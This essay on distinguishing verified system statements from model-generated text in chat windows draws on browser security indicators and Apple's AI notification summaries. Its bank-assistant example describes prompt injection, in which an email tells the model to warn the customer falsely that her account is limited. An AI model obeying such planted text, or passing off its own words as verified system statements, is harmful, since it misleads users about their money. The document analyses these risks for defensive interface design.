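# Letting users tell verified system statements apart from model-generated text

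## Who can vouch for what a chat window shows

A chat assistant answers typed questions with text from a large language model, which writes by repeatedly adding the next small unit of text (a token). In most commercial assistants, ordinary software around the model looks up orders and account balances, sends messages, and makes bookings. It shows the results in the same window as the model's prose, so the window holds two kinds of content. A *system statement* is a message whose content ordinary program code takes from a record the operator holds, with no language model writing any of it. *Model output* is any text a language model writes, including text that copies the look of a system statement, such as "Payment completed" when nobody has paid.

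Security engineers use the term *spoofing* for making untrusted content look as if it came from a trusted source. In a chat window, this can happen without anyone intending it, because models learn from text that contains many receipts, alerts and error messages, and can reproduce those formats in the middle of an ordinary answer.

This clearly matters in banking. Chee (2026), in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking*, reported in September that Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC were putting AI chatbots into their apps to help customers track their spending. In the United States, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to connect to users' financial accounts since May. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026), it can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities but cannot change anything in the accounts. Read-only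 access limits what the software can do directly, but it does not protect a customer who moves money herself after reading a false statement.

### From the question to the screen

Imagine a bank assistant whose customer has also connected her email inbox, so that the assistant can find bills. She asks how much is in her current account and whether anything needs attention this week. A few seconds later the window contains, among other things:

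- "Available balance: £1,204.50"
- "You have about £1,200, enough to cover Friday's rent."
- "Notice from your bank: we have limited your account. Confirm your details to restore access."

The balance came from the bank's ledger. The model wrote the sentence about the rent after receiving that figure. The model copied the notice from a stranger's email into its summary of the inbox. All three can appear in the same typeface, under the same name.

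Her question goes first to the bank's application, which adds the bank's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of tools (operations the model may request, such as fetching a balance or searching the inbox), then sends everything to the model. The model has no access to the ledger. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model sends a structured request with a tool's name and some arguments, such as "get balance, current account". The application's code reads the arguments, queries the database and returns the result to the model. This process repeats until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so which company can vouch for an action depends on whose code carried it out.

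At this point the figure 1,204.50 is still an entry in the ledger and a value in the application's memory, and a programmer could compare the two in one line of code. The application can then display the figure in one of two ways. It can pass the value straight to the *renderer*, the program that turns text and data into what appears on the screen, which prints it in a box that a developer designed in advance. Or it can add the value to the text that the model receives, and the model can write a sentence with it. In the second case, the number on the screen is model output. The model will usually copy it correctly, but nothing guarantees that the digits in the sentence match the ledger. If the model rounds the figure, drops the word "available" or transposes two digits, the program still runs without an error.

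OpenAI's *Reference*, a page for developers who build components that appear inside ChatGPT, shows this choice. A tool result can have three parts. `structuredContent` and `content` go to both the model and the component, while `_meta` goes only to the component. If a bank put the balance only in `_meta`, the model would not receive it and so could not answer the question about the rent.

However, a number displayed in a box may still have passed through the model. OpenAI advises developers to separate the tools that fetch data from the tools that draw components, partly because attaching a component to every tool call makes the screen redraw too often, and partly so that the model can work on the data before anything appears. If the model then passes an account balance to the drawing tool, the box displays whatever number the model wrote. Developers can instead have the model pass an account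 identifier and let the drawing tool look up the balance, so that the displayed figure comes from program code.

Some boxes come from outside tools, not from the bank or the model. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting models to such tools, announced in January that tools could return interactive forms and dashboards, which Claude, ChatGPT and other products draw inside the conversation. The chat product puts each of these components in a sandbox, a walled-off region of the page with restricted permissions, and can review its code before drawing it. These measures protect the product from the component's code but do not check whether the numbers in a dashboard are right. OpenAI also lets a component request that ChatGPT post a message supplied by the component, and lets the tool's developer write the short status text that accompanies a tool call,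 such as "Results ready". A user might reasonably think ChatGPT itself wrote a status line like that.

OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI on 7 October 2026, MacRumors reported. The feature lets ChatGPT answer with interactive interfaces, which OpenAI describes as visual content that people can explore and use directly. This makes appearance an even less reliable clue to where a statement came from. A tidy card with a heading and aligned figures used to suggest that a developer had laid it out and a database had filled it. Now the model may have generated the whole card.

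### Role tags and the user

The model's input does contain labels for who wrote what. The application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's instructions to the model, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the model's replies, and often "tool" for material fetched by a tool. (The customer normally never reads these system messages. They are different from system statements, which are meant for the customer and not written by a model.) Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used library for running models, explains that software then turns the list into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each speaker begins. The markers differ from model to model, even between two models that share the same base. If the software omits the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue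 the user's message instead of replying to it.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) notes that end users see only the rendered conversation, so the customer never sees these tags. Even if she could, they would not reliably show who wrote the text. The model may not have written everything under an "assistant" tag. Hugging Face describes prefilling, in which the developer writes the opening of a reply and the model continues from there. Developers also sometimes put made-up replies into the history as examples for the model to follow. The "tool" tag on the stranger's email correctly records that a tool fetched it, but does not show whether the bank sent it.

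Models also don't rely on the tags consistently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models work out who is speaking largely from the style of a passage, and that when style and tag conflict, they tend to go by the style. The paper traces *prompt injection* to this. In prompt injection, a model treats text in a page, email or file as an instruction, although the operator meant it only as material to read.

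The email in the bank example could therefore mislead the customer in two ways. It could contain the false notice, which the model faithfully copies into its summary. The model has then done its job and no injection has taken place, but the customer is still at risk of being fooled. Or the email could instruct the model to tell the customer that the bank has limited her account, and the model could follow that instruction. This second error is harder to trace, because the warning is in the model's own words and may not share a phrase with the email. In both cases, a customer who judges the notice by how official it reads is using the same cue that Ye and colleagues found models using.

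### Four meanings of "verified"

Suppose the bank responds by putting a green tick and the word "Verified" beside some messages. This is a *verified mark*, a badge, colour or other sign that shows the user something has passed a stated check. Its value depends on what was checked, which could be who issued the statement, whether anyone altered it afterwards, whether it matches a record, or whether it is true. People treat these as the same thing in ordinary speech, usually without causing problems.

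A statement can come from the right issuer and still be altered before the user sees it. Suppose a bank's payments program issues the message "Your transfer of £300 is pending". The chat software sends it through the model for a friendlier tone, and the window shows "Good news, your £300 transfer has gone through!" The bank did issue a statement about this transfer, and the message appears under the bank's name, but the model replaced "is pending" with "has gone through". A *speaker label*, the name, icon or account under which a message appears, does not prevent the text from being altered.

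Cryptography deals with alteration well. A *digital signature* is a code that a program computes from the exact contents of a message and a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can test the code, and the test succeeds only if that private key made it and nobody has changed the message since. Replace "pending" with "complete" and the test fails. An *HMAC* (hash-based message authentication code) does a similar job with one secret key for both making and checking. It uses a hash function H, which reduces any input to a short fingerprint. For a message m the code is

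H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m)),

where K₁ and K₂ are two variants of the secret key and ‖ means joining end to end. The checker repeats the calculation and compares results. This is fast, and it suits two of the bank's own servers that already share a key. It suits the customer badly, because anyone who can check an HMAC can also make one. She could not test the bank's codes without holding the means to forge them, and in a dispute the bank could not use such a code to prove that it had not written the message later.

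Both methods also depend on knowing whose key it is. Mail servers routinely sign outgoing messages, so the stranger's email may well carry a valid signature for the stranger's own domain.

A statement can arrive unaltered and still not match the record. If the bank signs everything that leaves its servers, it signs the model's sentences too. If the ledger entry is £1,204.50 but the model writes "Your balance is £1,240.50", the customer's app will still confirm that the bank sent exactly those characters. To catch the error, a program has to compare the number with the ledger, which a renderer can do before it displays anything.

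A statement can also match its record and still be false. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for the account-linking feature, gives two examples. The credit-report balance that ChatGPT shows is whatever the lender last reported to Experian, a credit bureau, and the report updates monthly, so someone who paid off a card last week may still see the old debt. When a connection to a bank breaks, ChatGPT may keep showing data from the last successful sync. In both cases the display can agree exactly with its source and still be wrong about how much money the person has or owes. Spending totals can also be wrong if a transfer or a card payment counts as spending. OpenAI sensibly tells users to check the source and date, but a bare green tick would discourage them from doing so.

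Truth does not depend on the other three, either. The model's remark that £1,200 will cover Friday's rent may be true even though no program has checked it. That depends on what else leaves the account before Friday, which the ledger does not yet show. So a bank can honestly mark who issued a statement, whether it has been altered, or whether it agrees with a record, and it would do better to name the check and the time ("matches ledger, 14:02") than to write "Verified".

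### A channel that the model cannot write to

Even when a tick has a well-defined meaning, a model can type one. The usual remedy in security engineering is a *trusted path*, a channel between user and system that other software can neither imitate nor intercept. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *trusted path*, only the user or the system's security functions can activate such a channel. Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows is an example, since ordinary programs cannot capture it to show a fake login screen. *SC-11 Trusted Path*, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, suggests two ways to make the system recognisable when it starts the exchange: an area of the display that other applications cannot access, or an identifier that nobody can spoof. *Trusted Path* (2016) records Ka-Ping Yee's 2002 version of the principle, which asks for a channel that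 is "unspoofable and faithful". A reserved panel that the model cannot touch but that displays the wrong balance meets only the first of these requirements.

Web browsers have tried to separate verified information from page content with padlocks and company names. In a chat window, the natural boundary is the edge of the message bubble. Model output fills the bubble, so a model can copy any mark inside it that consists of text, emoji or simple formatting, but it cannot write in a strip that the renderer reserves for system statements.

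Current design guidance only partly helps users tell what produced a message. Cloudscape Design System's *Generative AI chat* (2024), which Amazon Web Services publishes for people building such interfaces, instructs developers to help users "distinguish between authors of messages". It recommends one avatar for the user and one for the generative AI, but none for ordinary program code, which also produces messages in most of these windows.

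The guidance's own examples still include that third author. In one, a user asks for a list of storage folders, and the conversation shows an "Access denied" alert with the missing permission and the user's account identifier. A model could generate an alert with the same wording without any permission check having taken place. In another, the user sends feedback, and a bubble stacked beneath the AI's answer confirms that the software has collected it. Cloudscape Design System also recommends separate stacked bubbles for lists, tables and code, with an avatar on the first bubble only, to keep the screen clean. This probably makes the conversation easier to read, but it also makes a table from a database look the same as a table from the model.

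ChatGPT's interface guidelines also place model-written text next to app components. They call for a short model-written follow-up after each component, without repeating what the component shows, according to a developer who quotes them in *Control message after app tool call*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. In the developer's experience, the follow-up was often long and repeated the products the component had just displayed. A bank that followed the Cloudscape guidance exactly could put the ledger's £1,204.50, the model's "about £1,200" and the stranger's notice in three stacked bubbles under a single avatar.

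## Padlocks and company names in web browsers

Web browsers have shown a padlock for encrypted sites since the 1990s, first in the status bar at the bottom of the window and later beside the address. Researchers have spent much of that time testing whether people look at it, and no other attempt to mark trusted information beside untrusted content has been studied for so long. Browsers also have an advantage over many chat windows because a web page's author cannot write in the strip at the top of the window, where the browser puts its own information.

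Browsers showed a padlock when a site used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, and had a valid certificate. Certificate authorities, the organisations that browsers trust to issue certificates, give the most common kind to anyone who can show control of a domain name. A padlock beside "example.com" therefore meant that the connection was private and led to example.com, but it did not show that the person running the site was honest.

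### The line of death

Eric Lawrence, who had worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer, described the boundary between browser and page in *The Line of Death* (2017). The browser controls the pixels above the line and the website controls those below it. A website can make its pixels look like anything, including part of the browser, but a user who believes only what is above the line should be safe.

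The part of the browser window above the web page also contains material that the site chose. The site can set the tab's icon and title to anything. The domain name is accurate but may mislead. For example, a browser that shows paypal-account.com has loaded that domain, but the domain has nothing to do with PayPal. The rest of the address is even less reliable, because anyone who owns account-update.com can create a page at account-update.com/paypal.com.

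The strip is also too small for everything the browser must display, so some of its panels hang down over the page. Chrome used to give these panels a small arrow that crossed the line, which page content cannot do. Some sites drew their own arrow just below the line, and Lawrence expected most users to be fooled.

Applications that run inside the page have the same problem. Microsoft's Outlook.com showed the notice "This message is from a trusted sender" in the same area as the message, and phishers (fraudsters who imitate trusted organisations to obtain passwords and card details) put identical notices at the top of their emails. Model-generated text could imitate an alert inside a chat bubble in much the same way.

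Full-screen modes remove the line. A web page can ask to fill the whole display, and the browser then shows a short notice explaining how to leave. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, warns that if an attacker covers this notice, no pixels on the screen can be trusted. Lawrence says phones are nearly as bad because they have so little space that one app can imitate another app or the operating system. The touch version of Internet Explorer in Windows 8 hid its controls until the user made a gesture. A tester at Microsoft built a fake PayPal site that intercepted the gesture and drew fake controls in response.

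How much harm an imitation can do depends on what it imitates. As Chromium points out, a fake permission prompt cannot give a site access to the camera, because only the real prompt can change the browser's permissions. (Sites fake prompts anyway, because a user who clicks "Block" on a real one stops the site from asking again.) But a false statement, such as a wrong account balance, can do harm if someone simply believes it.

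Users would also have to know that the line exists, and Chromium reports from its own research that they do not understand it well. They care more about whether something looks familiar and has a logo or an account name than about where it appears on the screen. A chat product that reserves a strip for system statements would have the same problem.

### A browser window inside the page

In a *picture-in-picture attack*, a web page draws a complete browser window inside itself, with an address bar, a padlock and the site that the victim expects to see. Ye, Smith and Anthony built a closely related attack for the Netscape and Internet Explorer versions of the day (*Trusted Paths for Browsers*, 2005). They failed to paint over the real address bar, but found that a page could open a new window with all of its bars switched off and replace them with pictures that responded to the mouse. In the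 Netscape version, clicking the security icon opened a fake certificate window with details chosen by the researchers.

The browser followed its own rules. It displayed its own padlock only for encrypted connections, but it also displayed a picture of a padlock because a page contained one. Ye, Smith and Anthony derived two requirements from this. Nothing a page can display should look to a human like the browser's own messages, and the browser should always display its own messages, so that a genuine message appears beside any forgery and contradicts it.

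Colour alone does not meet the first requirement. Suppose the browser puts an orange border around its own windows and a blue one around windows with web content. A page inside a blue border can still draw a smaller window with an orange border. Asking each user to choose a secret phrase or a personal theme would help, but the researchers thought this was too much work for users.

Their solution was to make the borders change. Every half second, the browser used a random bit to make all its borders look either raised or sunken. A separate reference window, always open, changed in step with them. The website's server never received the bit, so a forged border could match only by chance. The probability of matching n times in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 over five seconds (ten bits). The reference window was added late, because some warning windows in the Mozilla browser froze all the other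 borders.

The researchers tested the design on 37 students, all of whom took part in every session. After a five-to-ten-minute explanation of the signals, the students watched a window for five seconds and judged whether it was genuine. With the reference window, they recognised 89% of both trusted and untrusted windows. When they had to compare a certificate window with the main browser window instead, they recognised 70% of trusted windows and 87% of untrusted ones. In a third version, borrowed from an older secure operating system, the borders stood still and the reference window changed colour according to where the mouse pointed. Students recognised 81% of trusted windows this way, not significantly fewer than with the moving borders. The researchers did not test this version with untrusted windows.

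These are good results, but the conditions were very favourable. More than half of the students were studying computer science or engineering, and all of them knew exactly which signals to look for and had no other task. Even so, they misjudged about one untrusted window in nine. Only a quarter said they always checked their browser's security features before sending private information. Ye, Smith and Anthony acknowledged that people often understand security but still put other things first, and left open whether anyone would watch the borders while working to a deadline.

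### A company name in the address bar

The certificate industry tried instead to give users more useful information. Before issuing an *Extended Validation* (EV) certificate, a certificate authority checks that the company legally exists, that its address and telephone number are correct, and that the person ordering the certificate is authorized to do so. Browsers displayed the company's legal name beside the web address, often in green. A Bank of America customer would see the name of a company registered in Delaware, and a phisher supposedly could not get the same certificate.

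*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested extended validation (EV) almost as soon as it appeared. In September 2006, the researchers had 27 people get to know two real sites, PayPal and Bank of the West, in Internet Explorer 7, which turned the address bar green for EV sites. One group saw the green bar and read the browser's help pages about it, another saw it without any explanation, and a control group never saw it. Everyone then classified 12 sites as legitimate or fraudulent. The fakes included picture-in-picture windows and *homograph* sites, whose addresses differ from the real one by a few pixels, such as bankofthevvest.com with two v's in place of the w.

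The green bar did not help people spot either attack. Participants who saw it without explanation performed much like the control group, and none mentioned using the colour. Participants accepted the picture-in-picture windows as legitimate 63% of the time. It made no difference whether the fake window matched the real one's colour scheme, and most people had trouble seeing the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Only three participants identified all three of these fakes. Two had tried features missing from the fakes, such as right-clicking, and the third rejected every pop-up window on principle.

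Lawrence saw something similar at about that time, when a large financial company showed the Internet Explorer team a printed screenshot of a picture-in-picture attack that nobody in the company's information security department could identify. He spotted it immediately because the inner window looked like Windows XP and the outer one like Windows Vista. He gave up on personal themes as a defence that day.

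Participants trained with the browser's help pages were more likely than the control group to accept both the picture-in-picture fakes and a genuine but odd-looking PayPal page. Jackson and colleagues attributed this greater trust to the help pages' description of the browser's phishing filter, which displays a warning on suspicious sites. Several participants who read it concluded that every fraudulent page would trigger a warning, so they were less careful when none appeared.

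A study of 27 people in three groups can easily miss a modest benefit. But the researchers had told everyone to look for fakes, so the green bar was more likely to help here than in ordinary use.

### Chrome's experiment

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of small samples by comparing two groups that each contained millions of Chrome installations. All six authors worked at Google, which could hide the company name from some Chrome users and observe what they did. For two weeks in January 2019, 1% of users on Chrome's standard release saw only a padlock on EV sites, while a control group of another 1% saw the padlock and the name. The researchers compared behaviour that might change if people felt less safe, such as leaving a page, submitting a form or letting Chrome fill in a saved credit card.

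| Behaviour on EV sites | Name shown | Name hidden | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the tab (share of visits) | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.03) |
| Submitted a form (per page visit) | 43.45% | 43.49% | +0.04 (−0.30 to +0.37) |
| Accepted a suggested credit card | 55.52% | 55.91% | +0.39 (−1.21 to +1.99) |
| Started a download (per page visit) | 3.77% | 3.44% | −0.33 (−1.05 to +0.38) |
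| Opened the Page Info panel | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.23 (−0.24 to −0.22) |

The confidence intervals are more informative than the lack of statistical significance because they indicate that any drop in form submissions from hiding the company name was probably smaller than a third of a percentage point.

Page Info, the panel that opens when a user clicks the padlock or the name, was the exception. People who saw the name opened the panel about twelve times as often, but did hardly anything more once there. They changed a site's permissions on 0.0031% of page loads, against 0.0025% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the name made people curious or was just a large target that people clicked by accident.

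The researchers also compared three measures on each of the 20 most-visited EV sites. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of these 60 comparisons should appear significant by chance, and six did. Only one remained significant after they lowered the threshold to 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. Visitors to that site loaded an average of 14.3 pages each without the company name and 18.6 with it. This measure did not adjust for differences in how much people browsed overall, so it is weak evidence that the name mattered there.

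Everyone in the experiment visited a genuine site at its genuine address, a limitation that adding more users would not fix. A careful customer who noticed that the company name was missing could have checked the domain, found it correct and carried on, and Chrome would have recorded no change in behavior. Thompson and colleagues accept that on a fake PayPal site with an obviously wrong address, the missing name might prompt someone to check the address. They argue that the case they tested is still the important one, because the company name was meant to help where the address does not.

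Surveys covered some situations that Google could not ethically or practically create in a live browser. One followed up a demonstration in which a researcher had registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments firm and obtained an EV certificate for it. The survey showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. The company name was always correct, but the country code beside it was correct for some groups and missing or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil for others. The code did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group remarked on it, and one of them wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." People said they were reassured by the padlock, the simple layout or their familiarity with the site. No more than 2% of any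 group mentioned the EV certificate.

A second survey, of 595 people, compared two versions of Apple's Safari browser, one that showed the company name and a newer one that showed only the domain in green. Respondents' comfort did not differ significantly between the two.

The last survey tested whether people could identify a site from its address. It showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to tinyurl.com. Six of the seven designs emphasised the true domain. When asked to identify the site, 85% of participants answered Google and only 13% went by the address. None of the designs made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. One participant felt very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should."

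Thompson and colleagues concluded that "modern browser identity indicators are not effective". Their surveys are weaker evidence than the field experiment because respondents weren't risking a real password, but the results agree with those of Jackson's laboratory study twelve years earlier.

### The certificate industry's reply

Certificate authorities, which charge more for EV certificates, objected. In August 2019, their trade group, the CA Security Council (later renamed the PKI Consortium), published *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* Its best evidence was that phishing sites rarely had EV certificates. In one study from RWTH Aachen University, EV certificates made up 7% of the certificates on honest sites and 0.4% of those on phishing sites. In another sample, none of the 3,494 encrypted phishing sites had an EV certificate.

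The company name was 17.5 times as common on honest sites as on phishing sites (7% versus 0.4%), so a person who saw one had good reason to feel safer. Its absence raised the odds of phishing by a factor of only about 1.07, because 93% of honest sites also lacked a name, compared with 99.6% of phishing sites. A missing name is informative only to someone who remembers that their bank's site normally shows one.

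The figures also don't show that anyone used the company name. The PKI Consortium argued that phishers avoided EV certificates because of the cost and because the issuer would revoke the certificate after one fraud. That is plausible, but the figures would be the same if customers didn't notice a missing name, because phishers would then have no reason to buy an EV certificate.

The group also compared the company name to a seat belt, which people notice is missing because belts are consistent and always there. It said browser makers had kept changing the design, so users never had the chance to learn it. It proposed a standard sign, with the padlock and address in green for sites with a confirmed identity and in black for the rest, and a few months of pop-ups to explain it. The point about consistency is fair, and no study has tested a sign that stayed the same across all browsers for ten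 years. The seat belt is a slightly awkward example, though, because many cars sound an alarm when a passenger leaves it undone.

Paul Walsh, who ran the security company MetaCert and was not a certificate authority, agreed with the browser makers that people overlooked the company name. In *The Insecure Elephant in the Room*, Walsh (2019) blamed the design, which put the name next to a padlock that meant something else, and called for a separate icon. He said he had data showing that a well-designed icon works, but advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt" because it came from his own company. In the thread *Displaying secure sites to Internet users*, on the mailing list where browser makers and certificate authorities negotiate, one participant dismissed Google's internal findings as "vendor marketing". Both sides had an interest in the outcome, though Google had published its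 numbers.

### Missing marks and active warnings

*Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019), Mozilla's announcement that Firefox would follow Chrome, cited "serious doubts whether users notice the absence of positive security indicators". A positive mark protects people only if they react when it is missing. During an attack, nothing on the screen changes or lights up, so users have to remember that the site normally has a mark and think to look for it while they are busy with something else, such as paying a bill.

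People learn from everyday browsing to ignore a missing company name. In Chrome's experiment, 6.18% of page visits were to EV sites, and the rest had no company name but were mostly fine. Even a genuine name could confuse people. The personal finance site mint.com, for instance, displayed "Intuit Inc."

Unlike a padlock, a warning appears only when a program detects something suspicious. Ideally, it fills the page and the user must deal with it before going on. Thompson and colleagues recommend such active warnings, for example when a domain closely resembles a popular one. They did not test any warnings themselves but rely on earlier work in which redesigned warnings about faulty certificates led fewer people to click through.

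The 2007 study offers some support. Participants accepted homograph sites 48% of the time when the browser displayed no warning and 11% when it displayed a yellow one. The warning may not explain the whole difference, because the sites with it imitated PayPal, while the sites without it imitated Bank of the West, which none of the participants had heard of. Nobody accepted a site that the phishing filter had blocked.

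Warnings work only when a program has detected the problem. The PKI Consortium cited test results in which Google's phishing filter protected users from about 79% of new phishing sites at first and 95% after two days, by which time most such sites had closed. Jakob Bohm, a software executive who replied to Thayer, objected that a policy of moving from positive to negative marks could not justify having no mark at all. His example was a customer whose bank is at example.com but who follows a link to example.net, where she sees a padlock and no warning. Peter Gutmann replied that Bohm was describing how EV certificates should work in theory, and that a decade of data showed they did not work that way.

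Bohm was right about the gap, but the evidence suggests that the company name would not have filled it. People can also misread a missing warning, just as they overlook a missing mark. The trained group in 2007 saw no warning and took that as a sign that a page was safe.

Attackers can imitate warnings too. Chromium's developers consider warnings generally less useful to imitate than reassuring marks, but note that tech-support scams display fake virus alerts to frighten people into paying. Fake notices in chat windows often use fear in the same way, as does the false message about a limited account in the bank example. A chat product also has more trouble than a browser detecting what to warn about, because most of what a model writes can't be checked against any record. If every such sentence carried a warning, users would soon stop noticing them.

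### What browsers show now

By 2019, certificate authorities had been selling the display of a company name in the address bar as a security mark for over a decade. Apple removed the name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome 77 moved it into Page Info in September 2019. O'Brien (2019), in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, explained that users did not appear to make safer choices because of the name, that it took up space, and that some names were confusing. Firefox 70 followed on 22 October. Its release notes did not mention the change until Walsh (2019) complained on a Mozilla mailing list and a Mozilla developer called the omission unintentional.

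Chrome kept the padlock for four more years. The padlock was a useful distinction when few sites used encryption. In 2013, only 14% of the top million sites did, according to TechSpot. Once nearly every site had a padlock, most phishing sites had one too. In 2019, the FBI told the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. In Google's 2021 research, which the technology site Thurrott quoted, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant.

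Google announced the padlock's replacement in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, May 2023) and introduced it with Chrome 117 that September. The new icon looks like a pair of sliders, a common symbol for settings. 9to5Google reported that it does not imply that a site is trustworthy and is more obviously clickable. Because encryption had become normal, Chrome no longer marked it, but continued to label unencrypted sites as insecure.

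Google announced in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would by default ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. More than a billion people who had chosen Chrome's stronger phishing protection were to get the change in April 2026. Chrome 154 reached its beta stage on 2 September, according to Chrome for Developers (2026).

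Such a warning would have been impractical in 2015, when only 30–45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS. By 2025, the share for public sites ranged from about 97% to over 99%, depending on the operating system. Chrome also avoids repeating the warning for unencrypted sites that a person visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

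The European Union has moved back towards displaying identities. Its revised rules on electronic identification require browsers to recognise and display *qualified website authentication certificates*, which also name the organisation behind a site. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit and colleagues, 2025) describes a bitter dispute over the rules. Security researchers and browser makers warned of harm to trust on the web, and supporters called their arguments disinformation. When the rule was still a proposal, the digital rights group EFF objected that experience had already discredited the approach. Bailey (2022), arguing the other side for the certificate company Entrust, quoted a complaint that browsers' refusal to display the certificates made them "unusable for traders and consumers".

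The detailed technical standards apply from 6 January 2027, according to *eIDAS*, a guide to the regulation. Chrome's developers have written code for these certificates, and Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* puts the details in the Page Info panel. In the 2019 experiment, people who saw no company name in the address bar opened that panel for about one in 5,000 EV page loads.

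## Text issued under an organisation's name: Apple, Grok and Air Canada

Browser users mostly overlooked the company name in the address bar, even though a certificate authority had checked it. The name above a message on a phone's lock screen or in a social media feed is harder to miss, because it is often the first thing people read. They assume that the named organisation wrote the message or at least approved it. That assumption has failed in several ways. iPhones displayed false headlines under the BBC's name, although the BBC had not written them. Journalists reported a chatbot's reply to a stranger as an admission by the company that runs it. An airline refused to honour what the chatbot on its website had told a customer.

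### False headlines from "BBC News"

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, can group a publisher's alerts and summarise them in a line or two. A language model writes the summary, but the phone displays it under the publisher's name. The feature reached the UK in December 2024. Within days, a summary displayed under the BBC News name began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom US prosecutors accuse of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. This probably made the false part easier to believe.

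Three weeks earlier, a summary of New York Times alerts had included "Netanyahu arrested", although the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A headline is already a short summary, so removing a word can make it false. Daring Fireball's *Jason Snell* (2025) quotes the technology writer Jason Snell, who suggested that Apple should eventually summarise the full article rather than the headline.

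In a blog post about the BBC's complaint, Willison (2024) wrote that he understood the summaries to come from a small Apple model running on the phone. If so, the BBC could not see a summary before its readers did. The phone had received the BBC's exact words and could have displayed them, but it instead displayed a summary under the BBC's name that nobody at the BBC or Apple had read.

The phone did mark its summaries, with a small icon of an arrow bent around a few horizontal lines that resembled text. Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) called the icon clever but argued that most users did not know to look for it, including people who had chosen to turn the feature on and knew that Apple called it a "beta", or unfinished, version. Even they could reasonably conclude that the BBC had reported Mangione's death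 or injury. The icon was accurate, and because the phone drew it, a model could not leave it off. But it had the same weakness as the green address bar, which was also accurate and which hardly anyone used.

The BBC complained to Apple in December but got no response until 6 January 2025. By then, summaries of BBC alerts had also included claims that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple promised a software update to show more clearly which notifications were summaries.

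Critics disagreed about who should control the feature. Snell wanted publishers to be able to opt out. Daring Fireball sided with Apple, arguing that notifications belong to the people who receive them, much as an email's sender cannot opt out of the recipient's spam filter. It added that an opt-out would not cover headlines that arrive through an email app or a news aggregator. This is a reasonable argument for letting users decide whether they want summaries, but not for putting the BBC's name on them. Guy English, whom Daring Fireball also quotes, had the simpler idea of putting the Apple logo on whatever Apple's software writes. This would have corrected the speaker label and left the choice about summaries with the user.

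Ten days after its promise, Apple went further and switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. For all other apps it kept the icon and put the summaries in italics, as BBC News (*Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*) and other outlets reported. It also added warnings about errors to the screens where people turn the feature on. One warning, quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*, reads, "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines."

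Of these changes, only switching the summaries off stopped false headlines. The phone relied on each app's App Store category, though, so some news apps apparently kept their summaries, according to heise online's *iOS 18.3*. The warnings are accurate, but a person sees them once, in the settings, perhaps months before a false summary appears on the lock screen.

### What italics tell a reader

Italics have one advantage in that the operating system applies them. The model supplies only the text, so nothing it writes can make its summary appear in upright type. A mark applied this way is much harder to evade than a sentence such as "This is an AI summary", which a model might leave out or get wrong.

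Writers already use italics for emphasis, film titles and foreign words, and nothing about slanted letters suggests that a machine wrote them. heise online doubted that italics would help, because users could not tell from them that a summary might contain errors. iDownloadBlog expected some people to wonder why half their notifications were slanted. These are opinions, and it appears that nobody has tested whether readers understand italics as a sign of AI authorship.

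The closest research looks at other features of AI text. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of AI writing tools, described the presentation of AI text as "underexplored". Its experiment varied how the text appeared on the screen, such as quickly, slowly, backwards or in random order. The researchers printed the AI's contribution in red and the text before it in black, but they did not test what readers inferred from the colours.

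In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), the researchers asked participants whether the page of search results they had just read contained an AI summary. Some missed a summary that was there or remembered one that was not. The researchers suggested that the label's small type and some participants' unfamiliarity with AI text may have contributed. One participant later wrote to say they had answered "no" by mistake because they were concentrating on other parts of the task. Someone glancing at a lock screen on the way to work would probably do worse than people reading a page for a study.

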